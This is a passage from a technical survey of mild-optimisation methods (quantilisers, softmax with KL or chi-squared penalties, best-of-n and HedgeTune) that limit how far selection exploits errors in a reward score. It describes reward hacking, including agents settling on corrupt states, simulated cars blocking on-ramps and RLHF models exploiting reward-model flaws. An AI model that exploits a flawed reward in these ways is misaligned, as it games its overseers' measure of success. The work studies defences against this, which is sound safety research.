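Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1 if two or more states can be corrupt. So can a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. The Bayesian agent can't find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on one state, and in some possible environment that state is worthless. This is consistent with the earlier result that random choice can't improve on taking the option with the highest corrected estimate. That result concerns average true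 value when the prior is correct, while Everitt and colleagues measure regret in the worst environment that their assumptions allow.

### Badly placed and randomly placed errors

Everitt and colleagues compare the quantiliser to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few orderings. A programmer can shuffle every list before sorting it, so that no ordering is reliably slow. Similarly, a quantiliser's choice is unpredictable, so a few corrupt states can't reliably coincide with it.

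Randomising does not help when corrupt states are placed at random. If the state with the highest observed reward is no more likely to be corrupt than any other qualifying state, picking it carries the same risk as picking at random, so a quantiliser would give up some reward without reducing the risk.

"At random" has to mean that corruption is unrelated to observed reward. Suppose a fault strikes 0.1 per cent of the states by chance but sets every affected reading to the maximum. The corrupt states then all rank at the top, where a maximiser will pick one. Randomised selection does help in this case, but it has to be the right kind. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which softmax selection spends nearly all its time in a corrupt state.

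### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with a softmax version of it. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward, and its last row gives the calculated reward for an exact quantiliser that picks evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

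| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Exact quantiliser (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers did much better with two or four goal tiles, as calculated. With one goal tile, the stricter thresholds did far worse than calculated, although all three thresholds admit the same two tiles. The tested agents must have departed from the exact rule somehow, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

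The quantiliser's results also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 0.4 for two or four goal tiles. A quantiliser that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there for the rest of the run. The average is therefore a poor guide to the result of a single run.

The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, because most tiles have a reward of 0.1 and the bound assumes that high rewards are common. The quantilisers did well because goal tiles were at least as numerous as corrupt ones. With one goal tile and nine corrupt tiles, an exact quantiliser would average only 0.09.

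### Choosing the base distribution

Taylor's guarantee for a quantiliser is relative to the base distribution, so it gives little assurance when that distribution is itself unsafe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls for a base distribution that can be sampled many times without ever producing a bad output. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution, so the paper suggests training a generative model on the actions that people take.

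A smaller q requires a safer base distribution. Suppose a chooser will tolerate one disaster in 10,000 decisions and wants q = 0.01. Disasters may then make up at most one in a million draws from the base distribution. To confirm this with 95 per cent confidence, the chooser would need about three million draws with no disasters. Collections of human demonstrations are rarely that large. A generative model can produce three million outputs, but someone still has to check them.

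A model of human behaviour also makes mistakes. If it produces outputs that no person would, and these score higher than its accurate imitations, they can fill much of the top fraction, as the gamed competition entries did. The guarantee still holds, but relative to the model's outputs rather than to human behaviour. Similarly, a language model makes a worse base distribution after reinforcement learning than before it, because it may have learned to exploit graders.

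When every option gets equal probability, the result depends on how the chooser counts options. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment in which many policies, or ways of behaving, collect their reward from the same corrupt state. A random draw from the highest-scoring policies then usually picks one that leads to that state. If one flaw accounts for hundreds of options, a chooser should group those options before assigning probabilities.

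If the chooser can recognise some bad options, removing them before ranking is usually better than raising q. Removing a tenth of the base distribution makes each remaining option only 1.11 times as likely, so an option's probability is capped at 1.11/q times its original value instead of 1/q times, and the removed options can't be chosen.

A base distribution can also be too weak. The cap on each option's probability applies to good options as well as bad ones. If people solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a 0.01-quantiliser can solve it at most once in ten. To succeed half the time, it would need a q of 0.002 or less, which would also let bad options become 500 times as likely. If the base distribution never produces a solution, no quantiliser will find one. Better demonstrators, or a base distribution specific to the task, can raise the success rate without loosening the cap.

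The boat race in CoastRunners shows why the base distribution matters. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantiliser would probably have to give up only about 20 per cent of the observed reward to choose from a large range of winning policies. That is plausible if the base distribution consists of human games, since players nearly always try to finish. Random steering would rarely finish a race, so a quantiliser that sampled from it would have few winning runs to choose from.

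In a reply to a reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter, a writer on risk-averse AI described training a quantiliser as an open problem. Sampling and ranking requires no training, but it takes at least 1/q samples per decision. Carey's method trains a network once, but on only a fraction q of the demonstrations. Both become impractical when good options are so rare in the base distribution that q must be very small.

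## Softmax selection and penalties for leaving the base distribution

A quantiliser treats nearly all the options in its top fraction alike, however much their scores differ. Under softmax selection, an option's score determines how much more likely it becomes. Softmax maximises the average score minus a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from the base distribution.

### From a penalty to exponential weights

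Write b(a) for the base probability of option a, s(a) for its score and p(a) for its probability under the chosen rule. The chooser looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(a) × s(a) − (1/β) × KL

The sum is the average score of the picks. A small β makes leaving the base distribution expensive, and a large β makes it cheap. Now define the softmax distribution:

p*(a) = b(a) × exp(β × s(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ b(a) × exp(β × s(a))

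Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives β × s(a) = ln(p*(a)/b(a)) + ln Z. Substituting this for the score turns the chooser's objective into

(1/β) × [ln Z − Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/p*(a))]

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of p from p*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when p = p*.

For the five answers scored 1 to 5, softmax with β = 1 has an average score of 4.45 and a KL divergence of 0.61, so its score after the penalty is 3.84. The penalised score is 3.62 for best-of-2, 3.58 for the draw from the top two-fifths and 3.39 for the maximum.

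So no rule can have a higher average score than softmax without a larger KL divergence. A quantiliser is optimal under a different constraint, which caps how much more likely any single option can become.

### The penalty in language model training

Developers use this objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a language model to maximise its score from a reward model, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original language model. As Kwa and colleagues explain, the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, where its errors should be small.

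Khalaf and colleagues state that the ideal solution to this training problem is the softmax distribution over whole answers. The size of the penalty sets β, and halving the penalty doubles β. Actual training only approximates this solution, and developers often adjust the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also models RLHF as exponential weighting. It finds that RLHF can amplify the reward model's errors when the learned reward diverges from true quality.

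### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n applies softmax weights to n draws from the base distribution instead of to every possible option. As β approaches zero, it picks uniformly at random among the draws, which is the same as drawing once from the base distribution. As β goes to infinity, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. If β stays fixed and n grows, it approaches exact softmax.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows how fast it gets there. When all scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between exact softmax and the sampled version is at most

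(1/n) × sinh²(β/2)

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and sinh²(β/2) grows roughly like exp(β)/4. A chooser with 100 draws can guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for β up to about 3.7, and one with 1,000 draws can do so for β up to about 6.0. Each tenfold increase in draws raises the largest allowed β by about 2.3.

Best-of-n can use KL divergence inefficiently because it ignores the sizes of the scores. The same paper gives an example of three options with base probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 per cent and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.23 and an average score of 0.42, while exact softmax with the same KL divergence (β = 4.5) averages 0.53. Best-of-10 does worse because it moves a lot of probability from the worst option to the middle one, although both score low.

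The inefficiency almost disappears when scores are evenly spread. Softmax and best-of-10 then reach the same average score with a KL divergence of 1.40 each.

### How much likelier an option can become

Softmax multiplies an option's base probability by exp(β × score)/Z, which has no fixed upper limit. Suppose one option has a base probability of one in a million and a score of 30, while all the others score close to zero. At β = 1, its unnormalised weight is exp(30)/1,000,000, or about ten million, and the weights of all the other options add up to about 1. Softmax therefore picks a different option only about once in ten million draws. The KL penalty for this shift from the base distribution is about ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, which is less than the 30 points the option adds to the score.

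Suppose a high-scoring option has a base probability of one in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 returns it at most once in 100,000 decisions. Best-of-n is also limited, because it can only pick an option that appears among its n draws, and an option with base probability b appears with probability at most n × b. This limit applies to soft best-of-n at every β, so with 100 draws it picks the high-scoring option at most once in 10,000 decisions.

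When n is small, soft best-of-n therefore approximates softmax poorly, and it is safer for the same reason. To match softmax exactly in this example, a chooser would need enough draws for the one-in-a-million option to appear regularly.

The argument that limits a quantiliser's hidden damage works for any selection rule if we know the most it can multiply a plan's probability under the base distribution. The table applies this argument to the trading plans, assuming that forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and hidden damage averages 1 per plan.

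| Rule | Largest multiplier | Average forecast | Guaranteed true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantiliser | 10 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 90.9 | 80.9 | 1.40 |
| Softmax, β = 0.10 | 10 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 1.30 |
| Softmax, β = 0.27 | 27 | 96.3 | 69.3 | 2.30 |

At the same KL divergence as the quantiliser, softmax has a higher average forecast but a much weaker guarantee. Its multipliers also depend on the forecasts. If one plan in a million had a forecast of 1,000, softmax would return it almost every time, even at β = 0.10. Converting the forecasts to score ranks first would prevent this, because no rank exceeds 1. On a long list, softmax over ranks makes no option more than β/(1 − exp(−β)) times as likely as under the base distribution, which is about 10 times for β = 10.

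Best-of-n is almost as exposed to errors at the very top of the ranking as a quantiliser with q = 1/n. Best-of-10 takes 9.6 per cent of its picks from the top 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the quantiliser. It also takes 35 per cent of its picks from below the top tenth, where the quantiliser takes none. If the bad options are few and all rank at the very top, best-of-10 scores lower on average than the quantiliser and is almost no safer.

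Limiting KL divergence from the base distribution gives much weaker protection than capping the factor by which any option's probability can increase. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution, the 0.1-quantiliser returns it at most 0.001 per cent of the time. Another rule with the same KL divergence could return it 20 per cent of the time while leaving the other options' relative probabilities unchanged.

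### When the scores have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty may not restrain selection at all if scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed with a finite average. In that case, for any target score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some selection rule exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

The proof constructs a rule that behaves almost exactly like the base distribution but slightly more often returns an option with an enormous score. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, which gives a base average of 1.5. The table shows what happens when the rule raises the probability of passing ever higher cut-offs:

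| Cut-off | Base probability of passing | New probability | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1% | 151 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,501 | 0.034 |

The average score grows roughly tenfold from row to row, while the KL divergence falls. If true values are light-tailed, their average must approach the base average as the KL divergence goes to zero. Selecting by such a rule would then produce a huge score with no improvement in true value. This holds even if the errors depend on true value.

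Exact softmax is undefined for these scores because the normalising constant Z is infinite for every positive β, as exp(β × score) grows faster than the probabilities shrink. A real language model has a finite number of possible answers, so Z is finite, but a few extreme scores could still dominate it.

The theorem shows that harmful rules exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which might allow true value to grow as well. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the score and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits raise the KL divergence, and the model can offset this by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall. This argument is informal,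 and it isn't clear how closely real training would follow it.

### When the error is independent and light-tailed

The same paper shows that the average true value under the optimal rule grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero if errors and true values are both light-tailed, errors are independent of true value, and true values have no upper bound.

Softmax gives each option a weight of exp(β × score). If the score is the true value v plus an error x, the weight equals exp(βv) × exp(βx). When v and x are independent, the error's factor cancels out of the probabilities of the true values, so the picks' true values have the same distribution as under softmax with a perfect score and the same β.

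On the earlier list, where half the options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, softmax with β = 2 picks a good option 88 per cent of the time, however large the normally distributed errors are. But larger errors increase its KL divergence from the base distribution, which is 2.3 when the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and 18.3 when they have a standard deviation of 3. A rule that chooses among n draws from the base distribution can have a KL divergence of at most ln n, so it would need at least 90 million draws to match exact softmax in the noisier case.

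The theorem is stated slightly too broadly, for every light-tailed error. For an exponential error with Pr(X > x) = e^(−x), Z becomes infinite once β reaches 1, and no optimal rule exists beyond that. The result holds only if the error's tails are thinner than any exponential, as normal tails are.

Kwa and colleagues' direct search for high-scoring strings suggests that extreme scores are hard to exploit without a large KL divergence, which adds to their evidence that real reward models mostly have light tails. The best string was so improbable that a chat model returning it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from its original version, yet the model's average score would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n needs about 1.7 million draws to reach the same KL divergence.

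However, the search was for arbitrary strings of tokens, which a chat model would almost never write. Fluent text that exploits a flaw in the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, may be common in the base distribution and so add very little KL divergence. The researchers conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect reward models.

### Randomising over actions or over states

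Everitt and colleagues use a small example to argue that softmax lacks the protection a quantiliser gives. In it, an agent can be in an honest state, where the true reward is just below 1, or a corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. One action leads to the honest state and all others lead to the corrupt one.

With 100 actions and an honest reward of 0.99, a softmax agent choosing among actions reaches the honest state at most 1 per cent of the time. Lowering β doesn't help, because even a random action leads to the corrupt state 99 per cent of the time. An ε-greedy agent, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, does no better. Everitt and colleagues' quantiliser picks one of the two states at random and stays there, so it has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the honest one.

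The comparison changes both the selection rule and the set of options, since the softmax agent randomises over actions and the quantiliser over states. If both choose between states, softmax with β = 1 picks the honest state 49.8 per cent of the time. If both choose among actions, the quantiliser does as badly as softmax, because the 99 corrupt actions all rank above the honest one. So almost all of the quantiliser's advantage here comes from choosing between states.

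The same mismatch affects the gridworld experiment, in which the softmax agent chose a new action at every step, whereas the quantiliser settled on one tile. The table includes a calculated result for an agent that draws one of the 25 tiles with softmax weights and stays on it. The value β = 5.5 is close to the best setting for all three grids.

| Average true reward | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
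|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over actions (tested) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Softmax over tiles, β = 5.5 (calculated) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Exact quantiliser over tiles (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Choosing among tiles closes between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gap between softmax and the quantiliser. The rest of the gap comes from how the two rules treat scores. Softmax gives the corrupt tile more weight than a goal tile because its observed reward is higher, and it sometimes picks empty tiles. A quantiliser excludes the empty tiles and gives the others equal weight.

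This remaining advantage can be large. If the honest state in the two-state example had a reward of 0.5, softmax over states with β = 10 would pick the corrupt state 99.3 per cent of the time. A quantiliser that accepts any state with an observed reward of at least 0.5 would pick the corrupt state half the time.

### A chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared (χ²) divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of p/b over a rule's picks, while chi-squared divergence averages p/b itself and subtracts 1. If a rule makes an option a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution, that option counts as 13.8 in the KL average and as a million in the chi-squared average.

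The 0.1-quantiliser has a chi-squared divergence of 9 from the base distribution. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. A rule with a chi-squared divergence of at most 9 can return it up to 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent under the matching KL limit and 0.001 per cent for the quantiliser itself.

The proposal rests on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a reasonable proxy, which must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. They say that reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This criterion is stricter than the one for over-optimisation, which can begin while the result is still better than no selection.

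One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated in ordinary driving. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely but stopped the cars queuing on the ramps from ever joining it. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so this behaviour hardly affects the correlation measured in ordinary driving.

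Their theorem puts a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. The standard deviations and r are those of the base policy:

(gain in true reward)/(its SD) ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/(its SD) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

To see why, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that true reward doesn't explain, and its variance is 1 − r². Moving from the base distribution to another changes any quantity's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base distribution. The unexplained part can therefore account for only a limited amount of the proxy's gain, and true reward must account for the rest.

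The theorem applies to choosing from a list as well as to training. If each option's score equals its rank, it rules out a result below the base average whenever the correlation is above these values:

| Rule | Chi-squared divergence | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.33 | any above 0 |
| Best-of-10 | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| Random draw from the top tenth | 9 | 0.85 |
| Best-of-100 | 49 | 0.97 |

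When the top 5 per cent of options are worthless and the others are worth their rank, the correlation is just under 0.73. The theorem then guarantees that best-of-n does no harm up to nine draws. Harm starts at 14 draws, so the guaranteed limit is fairly close to the real one in this case.

A chooser can estimate the correlation from a base sample without knowing the true values of the selected options. However, the sample may miss a rare disaster bad enough to ruin the true correlation.

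Chi-squared divergence also handles heavy tails better than KL divergence. If the scores have a finite standard deviation, selection can raise their average by at most that standard deviation times √χ². As the cut-off rises in the earlier table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.034, but the chi-squared divergence rises from 10,000 to a trillion.

Maximising the average score minus a multiple of the chi-squared divergence gives weights that grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. With a penalty that matches the KL penalty at β = 1 for small changes, the one-in-a-million option with a score of 30 becomes about 31 times as likely, compared with nearly a million times under softmax. Laidlaw and colleagues derive an objective that uses the square root of the divergence, which also gives weights that grow linearly with the score.

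### Results with the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions at each step, while theirs compares how often the agent and the base policy visit each situation, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step left patients far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

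The researchers tested both changes on the traffic and diabetes simulations, a pandemic simulation, a small gridworld about watering tomatoes, and a language model. For the language model, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. For visits, it shows the better of two versions they tried.

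| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

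Training with no penalty did far worse than the base policy on every task, and every penalty prevented most of that loss. Penalising visits clearly improved on the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes tasks, whereas penalising actions barely did.

The evidence favours chi-squared over KL less consistently. Chi-squared on visits was much better in the tomato task and slightly better in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but KL had the higher median in the pandemic task. For the language model, chi-squared was ahead by 0.13 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, though the chi-squared runs varied less.

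These comparisons also use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, which a developer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify this way. The theorem suggests a strength for chi-squared, the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), but none for KL. Across the strengths tested, chi-squared tended to be less sensitive to the exact strength.

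## Setting the strength of selection

The best value of n, q or β depends on the value-by-rank curve g, which a chooser can't know without measuring true values. A chooser with enough measurements can find the peak directly. One with fewer can estimate how large the score's errors are on average and limit selection accordingly, or lower the scores of doubtful options before choosing.

### Finding the peak with true labels

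A true label is a measurement of an option's true value, such as an expert's verdict on an answer. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting a set of labels once, perhaps from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for routine use. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, then looks for the selection strength at which average true value stops rising. For best-of-n it has four steps:

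1. Draw a sample from the base distribution and get a score and a true label for every option in it.
2. Replace each score with its score rank u.
3. For a trial value of n, calculate the slope of average true value, which is ∫ g(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du.
4. Adjust n until the slope is zero, then round to a whole number.

The factor (1 + n ln u) is negative at low ranks and positive at high ones. At n = 4 it changes sign at rank 0.78, so raising n slightly moves probability from options below that rank to options above it. The slope is zero when the true value gained above the crossing rank equals the true value lost below it. On the list where the top 5 per cent of options are worthless and the rest are worth their rank, this happens at n = 3.94, and best-of-4 gives the highest average true value, 0.62.

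For soft best-of-n, the algorithm simulates many batches of n draws. Within each batch it calculates the covariance between true value and score rank under the softmax weights, and it adjusts β until the average covariance is zero. (The main text of the paper gives a slightly different condition, but the derivation in its appendix supports this one.)

A zero slope can also mark a low point, if true value falls and then recovers, and g may have more than one peak. The labels that HedgeTune needs are enough to estimate the whole curve of average true value against n, so anyone using the method should plot the curve and check that the root is its highest point.

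### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule called Best-of-Poisson that has only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. The average n is therefore μ + 1, and because μ needn't be a whole number, the chooser can adjust the strength of selection smoothly.

Best-of-Poisson makes an option at score rank u (μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1)) times as likely as it is under the base distribution. These multipliers are very close to those of softmax over score ranks, which nobody can sample exactly from a language model. Khalaf and colleagues calculated that, for the same average rank, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 higher than that of softmax. With μ = 9, Best-of-Poisson draws ten options on average, its picks have an average rank of 0.90, and its KL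 divergence is 1.32.

Efficiency here refers to the score, not the true value. On the list whose top 5 per cent is worthless, Best-of-Poisson does best at a μ of about 3.5, where it yields a true value of 0.60, slightly less than best-of-4.

The researchers first tested HedgeTune on an artificial curve where the true value of an option at rank u is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), which peaks at u = 0.92. On a scale where the best option is worth 1, best-of-n yields 0.19 on average with one draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.32 with 80. HedgeTune found the setting with the highest average true value for both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. For soft best-of-n, the simplest estimates were numerically unstable.

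In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, whose scores served as the true values. They repeated each set-up with a quarter of the labels corrupted and with four random seeds, then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As selection strengthened, true value rose and then fell in some runs, fell from the start in others, and in a few fell or stayed flat before rising. The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. A strength tuned for one reward model may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even if the developer trains both in almost the same way.

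When true value under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β reached the same peak and then stayed nearly level. It therefore protected against drawing too many answers but did not raise the peak.

### Which options to label

HedgeTune relies on labels that describe g accurately at the ranks that matter. Random labelling usually does not ensure this. Of 1,000 options labelled at random, only about ten lie in the top 1 per cent, yet 63 per cent of the picks under best-of-100 come from that group.

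Scores are usually much cheaper than labels. A chooser can score a very large sample, divide the ranking into bands and label the same number of options from each:

| Score rank | Labels if random | Labels if equal | Best-of-10 picks | Best-of-100 picks | Best-of-1,000 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 900 | 250 | 35% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 90 | 250 | 56% | 37% | under 0.01% |
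| 0.99 to 0.999 | 9 | 250 | 9% | 54% | 37% |
| Above 0.999 | 1 | 250 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To estimate what a rule would yield, the chooser weights each label by how often the rule picks options of that rank. When the labelled options are chosen at random and n is large, nearly all the weight falls on a few labels. The next table shows how many labels would give an equally precise estimate if the rule itself picked the options to label. It assumes that true values vary by the same amount at every rank and ignores changes in their average within a band.

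| Draws (n) | 1,000 random labels are worth | 250 labels in each band are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 306 |
| 10 | 190 | 257 |
| 100 | 20 | 269 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 240 |

Equal bands make estimates somewhat less precise for the base distribution but much more precise at high n. Someone who has already chosen n = 100 could instead label 1,000 outputs picked by best-of-100, but those labels would provide little information about best-of-10.

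The difference matters most when a flaw affects only the very top. Suppose every option is worth its rank except the top 0.1 per cent, which are worthless. The best setting is then 31 draws, which yields an average true value of 0.94. A random sample of 1,000 labels has a 37 per cent chance of including none of the worthless options. True value would then appear to keep rising with n, but a chooser who drew 1,000 options would get only 0.37 on average. With equal bands, all 250 labels above rank 0.999 would reveal the flaw. If none of those 250 options were bad, the chooser could be 95 per cent confident that at most 1.2 per cent of the band was bad.

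To label by bands, the chooser must score at least 250,000 options so that the top band contains 250. The chooser must also weight each label by the share of the ranking it represents, because HedgeTune's calculation treats the labelled options as evenly spread across the ranking.

Comparing many settings on the same labels also brings back the optimizer's curse, so whoever chooses the setting needs a fresh set of labelled picks to forecast how well it will perform.

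### Setting q from the average error

A chooser with too few labels to trace g may still know how large the score's errors are on average. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen proposes calculating q from an upper limit on that average instead of picking q by hand.

Call this limit k, so that the average error among a quantiliser's picks is at most k/q. Gillen notes that with this information the rule with the best guarantee is always a quantiliser. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the guaranteed true value is

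1 − q/2 − k/q

which is highest at q = √(2k).

| Average error (k) | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.96 |

When the score has a tenth of the error, the best q is about a third as large. For the trading plans, whose forecasts run from 0 to 100 and whose hidden damage averages 1, the best q is 0.14.

In Gillen's main proposal, which is more elaborate, the agent has a probability distribution for the true value of each option and a limit on how badly that distribution fits the true values on average. It then picks the selection rule that does best in the worst case that limit allows. This rule is often a quantiliser, but it sometimes gives less probability to the very highest scorers because their estimates are too uncertain.

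The limit on average error can come from labelled options that were not used to build the score, with a margin added for sampling error. With 1,000 random labels and errors between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.039 at 95 per cent confidence. If the measured average error is 0.01, this margin raises the smallest supported q from 0.14 to 0.31. Limits derived from theory can be looser still. Gillen cites a limit of about 16 per cent for an image classifier whose actual error rate was about 1.8 per cent. Gillen's own examples use invented limits.

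A commenter objected that the rule reduces the damage from overrated options without removing it, and Gillen agreed. The commenter also expected people to be tempted to allow slightly more selection each time, and to find out what level was dangerous only after passing it. Gillen hoped that a calculated q would be less tempting to change than an arbitrary one.

Another commenter argued that almost every way of restraining an optimiser is the best defence against some set of possible errors, so a method should be judged by whether that set resembles the errors that actually occur. Gillen accepted this, but replied that a limit on average error has a clear meaning and can be measured. The objection is still strong, because the rule always guards against errors concentrated among the top scorers. In the example of options with equal normal errors, the average error size is 0.8, and the rule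 would draw at random from roughly the top 60 per cent. That yields about 0.4, while taking the top scorer of 100 yields 1.77.

### Coverage and squared error

Some theorists measure the score's error by its square, which penalises large errors more heavily. Let ε be the root mean square error over the base distribution. The average size of the error among a rule's picks is then at most ε × √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the rule's chi-squared divergence. For best-of-n, this comes to ε × n/√(2n − 1). With ε = 0.05 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the limits are:

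| Draws (n) | Average score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | over 1 | none |

A small n keeps the possible error low but may miss the best answers. Coverage is how often the base distribution produces the answers that a better chooser would want. Suppose an expert would give a certain answer half the time and a language model gives it once in 1,000 attempts. A chooser needs about 700 draws from the model to have an even chance of seeing that answer, and with that many draws the limit on error may be too loose to be useful.

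*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), the earlier paper proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable guarantee on average true value, even with a well-chosen n. The earlier paper's alternative maximises the average score minus a chi-squared penalty, which gives no probability to options that score below a cut-off. Extra draws don't weaken this method's guarantee. Researchers call this kind of method pessimistic because it allows for the score being too high wherever the base distribution provides little evidence.

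The theoretical advantage over best-of-n can be small. For the list in the table, the best guarantee from a rule of this form is 0.804, compared with 0.799 for best-of-14. The proof that best-of-n is inferior relies on harder cases, in which a few answers are rare under the base distribution but very valuable. When every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is also optimal.

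In Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with the best choice of n mostly either gave better results than the pessimistic rule or needed fewer draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls the pessimistic rule overly conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Adam Block is an author of all three papers, so this criticism comes partly from one of the rule's designers. The rule's practical advantage is that drawing too many answers doesn't make results worse, though users still have to set the strength of its penalty.

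### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-n because they measure success by win rate. This is the probability that the chosen option is truly better than a random draw from the base distribution, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the score's error as the share of random pairs it misorders.

They argue that these measures suit language models better because developers usually train and test reward models on comparisons between answers. Squared error also depends on the units of the score, so doubling every score changes the squared error even though best-of-n still chooses the same answers.

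The central step of their proof leads to a rough way of setting n. Because best-of-n multiplies an option's probability by at most n, a score that misorders a share ε of random pairs misorders at most n × ε of the comparisons between a pick and a random option. The score itself predicts a win rate of n/(n + 1), so the true win rate is at least

n/(n + 1) − n × ε

With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed win rate is highest at nine draws, where it is 81 per cent. With ε = 0.1, no number of draws guarantees more than the 50 per cent obtained without selection.

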